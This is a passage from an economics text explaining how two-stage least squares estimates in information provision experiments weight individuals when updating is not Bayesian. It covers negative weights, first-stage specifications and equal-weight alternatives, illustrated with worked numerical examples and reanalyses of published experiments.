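The level of rigidity is less certain than its changes. If one household always forecasts 8% and another always forecasts 2%, beliefs look rigid, even if both households follow the news closely and disagree only about the long run. Careless answers make beliefs look less rigid because they weaken the link between one month's forecast and the next. If people answered more erratically in the confusion of early 2020, part of the measured fall in rigidity would reflect worse reporting rather than greater openness to news.

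The rise in rigidity after 2021 also seems to conflict with Weber and colleagues' finding that households paid more attention to inflation as it increased, since closer attention should make their information more accurate and lower rigidity. But the two studies measure different things. Weber and colleagues recorded how people responded to a fact that a researcher showed them, mostly in forecasts for the coming year. Gemmi and Mihet measured how much people changed their forecasts of inflation three years ahead from one month to the next, using whatever information they had found themselves. A household can know the latest inflation rate precisely and still doubt that it helps much in predicting prices three years ahead.

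## Estimating how beliefs affect behaviour when updating is not Bayesian

Firms that expect fast economic growth may hire more than firms that expect slow growth, but this does not show that optimism leads to hiring. A firm with a full order book has a reason to hire, and it may also take its orders as a sign that the economy is strong. Economists get around this by giving information to randomly chosen firms. The random choice has nothing to do with order books, so if firms that read an optimistic forecast then hire more than the others, the forecast must be the cause.

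### From a forecast to an effect of beliefs

The usual method is two-stage least squares (TSLS). The first stage is a regression that predicts each firm's posterior from its random assignment. The second stage is a regression of hiring on the predicted belief instead of the actual one, which removes the influence of order books. With two groups and no other variables, this reduces to a division:

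effect of beliefs = difference in average behaviour / difference in average posterior

Suppose a randomly chosen half of a sample of firms reads a forecast of 2% growth and the other half reads one of 4%. Afterwards, the second half expects growth to be one percentage point higher on average, and its employment rises by 0.26 percentage points more. The estimated effect is therefore 0.26 points of employment growth per point of expected growth. Economists call the random assignment an instrument for beliefs.

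The division is valid only if the forecast affects hiring solely through expected growth. If the forecast also makes firms more certain, and certainty encourages hiring, the estimated effect of expected growth wrongly includes the effect of certainty. Vilfort and Zhang therefore advise against changing several beliefs at once. When uncertainty matters, they suggest an active control design, because two equally precise forecasts reduce uncertainty equally under the normal learning formula.

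This advantage of active control can disappear when updating is not Bayesian. The conservative respondent described earlier was much less certain after a signal of −2% than after one of 2%. Two groups of such people, one shown each signal, would differ in uncertainty as well as in expected inflation, even if they trusted both signals equally.

### How much each person counts

People differ in how much their beliefs affect what they do, so a single estimate has to be some kind of average. Suppose half of the firms above are fast learners, with a learning rate of 0.8, and the rest are slow learners, with a rate of 0.2. The two forecasts are two points apart, so expectations differ by 1.6 points among the fast learners and 0.4 points among the slow learners. If an extra point of expected growth raises employment by 0.1 points in fast learners and 0.9 points in slow learners, employment differs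 by 0.16 and 0.36 points respectively. Averaging over all firms gives the example's differences of 1 point in expectations and 0.26 points in employment.

The average effect across these firms is 0.5, almost twice the estimate. TSLS gives the fast learners four fifths of the weight because the forecasts move their beliefs four times as far. A firm whose belief would be the same after either forecast gets no weight. If almost nobody's belief moves, as in the surveys that Weber and colleagues ran when inflation was high, TSLS divides by a number close to zero and the estimate is mostly noise.

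In a passive control design, where upward and downward revisions can cancel out, researchers let the first stage predict a different shift for people with different priors. Vilfort and Zhang show that the estimate is then an average of individual effects with

weight = predicted shift × actual shift / average of this product

A person's actual shift in belief is the difference between the posterior she would have with the information and the one she would have without it. Her weight in the estimate is negative if the first stage predicts a shift in the opposite direction to her actual one, while predicting the right direction for most others. If some weights are negative, the estimate can lie outside the range of individual effects, and can even be negative when every individual effect is positive.

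Negative weights also occur outside information experiments. Blandhol, Bonney and colleagues (2022) show in *When is TSLS Actually LATE?* that TSLS with control variables generally gives some effects negative weight, unless the regression is "saturated", meaning that it has a separate control for every combination of those variables' values.

### A negative weight in numbers

Suppose the treated firms read a forecast of 4% growth, and the first stage predicts a shift of 2 − 0.4 × prior. Three equally large groups of firms produce exactly this line:

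| Prior | Learning rate | Actual shift | Predicted shift | Product |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.6 | +1.8 | +1.6 | 2.88 |
| 4.5% | 0.4 | −0.2 | +0.2 | −0.04 |
| 8% | 0.25 | −1.0 | −1.2 | 1.20 |

When firms with a prior of 4.5% read 4%, they lower their expectations, but the line predicts an increase. The predicted shift is zero at a prior of 5% instead of 4%, so any firm with a prior between 4% and 5% would get a negative weight.

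The line is in the wrong place because firms with low priors learn faster in this example. If learning rates were unrelated to priors, the line would cross zero at 4% and cause no problem. But learning rates and priors are probably related in practice. Kumar, Gorodnichenko and Coibion (2023) asked firms how fast they expected GDP to grow and how sure they were. The correlation between the mean and the variance of the firms' beliefs was 0.78, and the learning formula implies that less certain firms revise more.

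### Four ways to specify the first stage

Researchers have used four versions of the first stage in passive control experiments. Davide Cantoni and co-authors let the predicted shift depend only on whether the prior is above or below the fact. Zoë Cullen and Ricardo Perez-Truglia made it proportional to the perception gap. Jäger and co-authors used the gap plus a constant shift for everyone treated. Kumar and co-authors used the prior plus a constant.

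The table shows all four applied to the three groups of firms. The assumed effect of an extra point of expected growth is one job in the firms with priors of 1% and 8%, and six jobs in those with a prior of 4.5%, so the average effect is 2.67 jobs.

| Predicted shift depends on | Weight, prior 1% | Weight, prior 4.5% | Weight, prior 8% | Estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sign of the gap | 60% | 7% | 33% | 1.33 |
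| Gap | 57% | 1% | 42% | 1.05 |
| Constant and gap | 71% | −1% | 30% | 0.95 |
| Constant and prior | 71% | −1% | 30% | 0.95 |

The versions with a constant give an estimate below one job, although no firm has an effect that small. Their estimates agree because every treated firm read the same forecast.

Vilfort and Zhang recommend using the sign of the gap or the gap itself, without a separate constant for treatment. With the sign, each person's weight is proportional to how far her belief moves, as in an active control design. With the gap, people whose beliefs started far from the fact get even more weight, but the estimate is often more precise. Neither estimate is close to the true average in the example, because both give little weight to firms whose beliefs hardly move.

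In the *Online Appendix for "Interpreting TSLS Estimators in Information Provision Experiments"*, Vilfort and Zhang simulate 10,000 people who have priors spread evenly between 0 and 2 and receive a signal of 1. People with higher priors are less certain. Both recommended versions give a coefficient of 0.077, while the versions with a constant give 0.039. They attribute this drop to the 14% of people with negative weights.

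The simulation's formulas suggest that adding a constant to the gap distorts the estimate mainly by roughly halving the positive weight on many people with low priors, whose behaviour responds most to their beliefs. For someone with a prior of 0.25, the constant lowers the weight from 0.66 to 0.34 of the average. The negative weights add up to only about −0.5% of the total, and setting them to zero would barely change the coefficient. A badly placed line can therefore distort an estimate even if hardly anyone has a negative weight.

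### What people's updating has to satisfy

The recommended versions need people's beliefs to move toward the fact, but they do not need Bayes' rule. In their June 2024 draft, Vilfort and Zhang state three conditions:

- Signal monotonicity: a larger number never leads a person to a lower belief than a smaller number would.
- Control-group stability: reading a number equal to her prior leaves a person with the same expectation as reading nothing.
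- Treatment-group neutrality: a person would draw the same conclusion from a given number in either treatment group.

A passive design needs monotonicity and stability, and an active design needs monotonicity and neutrality. Vilfort and Zhang's September 2025 revision no longer uses these names. In place of stability, it assumes that people treat a figure above their prior as higher than no news and a figure below their prior as lower.

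Monotonicity holds under Bayes' rule if people think that larger signals favour larger values of the unknown quantity. This means that, for any two possible growth rates, a higher forecast raises the likelihood ratio in favour of the higher rate or leaves it unchanged. The posterior odds of the higher rate then also rise or stay the same. Since this is true of every pair of rates, the posterior distribution and its mean move up or stay the same.

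The Grether model raises the likelihood ratio to a positive power, which does not change whether the ratio rises or falls. The prior odds are the same whichever forecast the person reads, so the exponent on the prior doesn't matter either. Under anchored updating, the mean also rises with the signal as long as the anchor does not fall. The anchor stays the same for a conservative person and rises with the signal for someone who anchors on the displayed number. A sample can therefore mix people who follow different rules among these, with different parameters.

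Even a Bayesian can violate monotonicity, the assumption that a higher signal leads to a higher belief. The Bayesian in the earlier example who suspected that an inflation figure might be arbitrary lowered her forecast by less after reading −2% than after reading 0%. The lower figure left her with the higher belief, so an active design with these two figures would give her a negative weight. Monotonicity can also fail when the information is about a different quantity. For example, some households may think that high unemployment means lower inflation, and others may think the opposite.

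Neutrality depends on how the researcher presents the forecasts. Suppose a household expects 2% inflation. If it reads a 3% forecast from the central bank and has a learning rate of 0.5, it moves to 2.5%. If it reads a 5% forecast from an unknown website and has a learning rate of 0.1, it moves only to 2.3%. The household responds monotonically to each source, but the higher forecast leaves it with the lower expectation. Using similar sources and the same wording for both groups reduces this risk.

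### Monotonic updating without stability

The proof of monotonicity compares two signals, but a passive control experiment compares a signal with no signal. A person's beliefs can be ordered correctly across signals and still violate stability.

For example, suppose a worker with base-rate neglect is unsure what share of requests for a raise succeed. Her prior is a Beta(2,8) distribution, with a mean of 20%. A prior exponent of 0.5 turns this into a Beta(1.5,4.5) distribution, with a mean of 25%, before any evidence is included. She then learns that one of six colleagues who asked for a raise got one, a success rate of 17%.

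| Updating | Belief if 1 of 6 succeeded | Belief if 2 of 6 succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bayes' rule | 18.8% | 25.0% |
| Base-rate neglect, χ0 = 0.5 | 20.8% | 29.2% |

Her belief is higher after two successes than after one, so her updating is monotonic. But her belief rises even after one success in six, which is below her prior of 20%. If her belief would have stayed at 20% without the information, the recommended specifications give her a negative weight.

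The problem remains if just answering the question again makes her neglect her prior. She would then report 25% in the control group, but 23.3% if she learned that two of nine colleagues, or 22%, had succeeded. Her belief would be lower with the evidence than without it, even though the evidence is above her prior.

Base-rate neglect does not cause this failure when beliefs are normally distributed, because it widens the prior without moving its mean. It matters when beliefs are skewed, such as beliefs about rare events.

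Skewed beliefs can violate stability even under Bayes' rule. Suppose a household assigns a 90% probability to inflation of 1% and a 10% probability to inflation of 11%, so its mean is 2%. It then reads a forecast of 2.5%, which it believes has a standard error of two percentage points. The forecast practically rules out 11%, so the household's expectation falls to 1%, even though the forecast was above its prior mean.

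Outside news can also reverse the comparison between the treatment and control groups. Suppose a Bayesian household in the treatment group has a prior of 6% with a variance of 4, and reads a figure of 4% with a noise variance of 4. Its expectation falls to 5%. It later hears an equally precise report of 0%, and its expectation falls to 3.3%. In the control group, the same household would have heard only the later report and moved to 3%. The 4% figure was below the household's prior but left it with a higher final expectation, because the figure made it less uncertain and so less responsive to the later report. Active control is less vulnerable to this problem, since both groups receive a figure first.

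These failures are most likely when the fact is close to the person's prior. Vilfort and Zhang note that stability need not be exact as long as the signal's own effect outweighs any drift. If the worker learned that none of six colleagues had succeeded, her belief would fall to 12.5%, and the sign would be correct.

When respondents echo the displayed number, TSLS underestimates the size of the effect of beliefs on behaviour, because it divides by the reported shift in beliefs, which is larger than the real one. In the earlier example, where echoing raised the measured learning rate from 0.5 to 0.7, the estimate would be 71% of the true effect. This error occurs even though echoing does not violate monotonicity or stability and the weights are all positive, and none of the four specifications removes it.

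### Two experiments reanalysed

Vilfort and Zhang applied all four specifications to the experiment by Kumar and co-authors. Some firms read that professional forecasters expected GDP to grow by 4%, and the control group read nothing. The researchers measured how much each firm's decisions over the next six months differed from its earlier plans. The table gives the size of the estimated effects relative to the specifications with a constant.

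| Outcome | Sign of the gap | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price of main product | about 1/2 | about 2/3 |
| Employment | 60% | 50% |
| Advertising budget | about 1/3 | about 1/3 |

The effect on advertising was statistically significant only with a constant. For prices and employment, the clearest differences between specifications were only marginally significant (p ≈ 0.08). The constant made these estimates larger but the simulated ones smaller, so researchers cannot correct for it by assuming a bias in one direction.

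Negative weights are a plausible cause, but Vilfort and Zhang do not claim to have proved that they are the cause, because nobody observes what a treated firm would have believed without the forecast. The forecast may also have changed firms' uncertainty, which the original experiment studied separately.

The experiment by Jäger and co-authors on German workers gave a different result. Using the sign of the gap raised the estimated effect of wage expectations on the intention to ask for a raise by 30% to 40%, though the increase was not statistically significant. The other three specifications, including the gap specification, which has no constant, gave similar estimates. Negative weights therefore seem to matter little here, and the extra weight on workers with large gaps is a better explanation for the increase.

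Vilfort and Zhang divided the workers into ten groups by perception gap. Two groups had especially large effects relative to their weight: those who overestimated by about 9% to 23%, and those who underestimated by about 16% to 22%. Effects were smaller among workers who overestimated by more than 23%. One explanation is that people whose decisions depend on wages gather information beforehand, so they are rarely far wrong. If so, multiplying by the gap again gives extra weight to people whose behaviour depends least on the belief.

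### Equal weights for everyone

Dylan Balla-Elliott (2023), in *Identifying Causal Effects in Information Provision Experiments*, tries to recover the average effect with everyone weighted equally. He assumes that updating is linear, meaning that each person closes a fixed fraction of the gap between her prior and any signal. In an active design, a researcher can then calculate this fraction, the learning rate, for each person by dividing her revision by her gap.

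The method, local least squares, compares people with similar learning rates, controlling for their priors and the signals they could have seen. Within each group, beliefs differ only because people randomly received different signals. The researcher estimates an effect for each group and averages the results across people. In the first example, with forecasts of 2% and 4%, the estimated effect is 0.1 for the fast learners and 0.9 for the slow ones, so the average is 0.5 instead of 0.26.

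A passive design needs further assumptions because the control group receives no signal, so researchers can't observe its learning rates. They can either rank people by the variance of their prior beliefs, assuming everyone considers the signal equally noisy, or predict learning rates from personal characteristics. A panel design, which records the same people's beliefs and behaviour before and after the information, needs no assumption about updating. It does need some people whose beliefs hardly change, so that researchers can estimate how behaviour would have changed without a change in beliefs.

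A later version of the paper, from 2025, reanalyses six experiments:

| Belief and behaviour | Design | Standard estimate | Equal weights | Standard error, equal weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earnings by field of study; choice of degree | Panel | 0.32 | 0.87 | 0.33 |
| House prices; investment | Panel | 1.15 | 1.80 | 0.38 |
| Gender wage gap; support for equality policies | Active | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
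| Recession risk; perceived risk of losing one's job | Active | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.37 |
| GDP growth; firms' employment | Passive | 0.47 | 1.79 | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| Other people's protest plans; own willingness to protest | Passive | 0.68 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

The estimate rises in five of the six, which fits the idea that people with the most at stake already have firm beliefs and revise them least. But in the panel and active designs, the increase is always less than two standard errors of the new estimate. The two largest changes relative to these standard errors go in opposite directions, and both are in the passive designs, where the method relies on the most assumptions.

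The employment result comes from the same experiment by Kumar and co-authors in which Vilfort and Zhang's recommended specifications cut the estimated effect roughly in half. Balla-Elliott's estimate nearly quadruples it. Both results can be right because they are averages for different firms. Firms whose beliefs moved a lot may have changed their hiring only a little, while firms that barely revised their beliefs might have responded strongly to a larger change. But estimates of how much expectations affect hiring vary widely with the weights given to different firms.

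An equally weighted average is more useful for predicting what would happen if everyone's expectations rose by one point. A central bank considering an information campaign may care more about the people whose beliefs the campaign would change, and the TSLS weights are reasonable for that purpose.

### When updating is not linear

Balla-Elliott's method still works under conservatism and the Grether model if beliefs are normal, because under both the mean still moves by a fixed fraction of the gap between the prior mean and the signal. The many survey respondents who keep their old answers are a more serious problem.

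Suppose every firm expects 4% growth and has a learning rate of 0.5, but half of them are hesitant and keep their old belief unless the formula would change it by at least one percentage point. Researchers show each firm a forecast of either 3% or 1%, chosen at random. Each extra percentage point of expected growth leads any firm to employ one more person, and hesitant firms employ two more people than other firms with the same belief.

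| Firms | Forecast read | Posterior | Employees | Measured learning rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Responsive | 3% | 3.5% | 103.5 | 0.5 |
| Hesitant | 3% | 4.0% | 106.0 | 0 |
| Responsive | 1% | 2.5% | 102.5 | 0.5 |
| Hesitant | 1% | 2.5% | 104.5 | 0.5 |

Balla-Elliott's method compares firms with a measured rate of 0.5 and has to exclude those with a rate of zero. Among the remaining firms, those that read the 3% forecast and those that read the 1% forecast both have 103.5 employees on average. The estimated effect of beliefs is therefore zero, although the true effect is one job in every firm. The estimate is wrong because the forecast determined which hesitant firms stayed in the comparison, so the two groups are no longer alike.

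Ordinary TSLS keeps every firm. Average expectations are 3.75% with the higher forecast and 2.5% with the lower one, and average employment is 104.75 and 103.5, so the estimate is 1.25/1.25, or one job per percentage point. TSLS requires only that the higher forecast leave each firm with an expectation at least as high as the lower one would.

In a passive design, differences in trust can lead the method to group households incorrectly, even if everyone is Bayesian. A household with a prior variance of 4 that assumes the source's noise variance is 12 has a learning rate of 0.25. One with a prior variance of 2 and an assumed noise variance of 2 has a learning rate of 0.5. Ranking the two by prior variance therefore gives the wrong order of learning rates. Households with the same prior variance can also have quite different learning rates. Asking respondents how far they trust the source would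 help researchers group them correctly.
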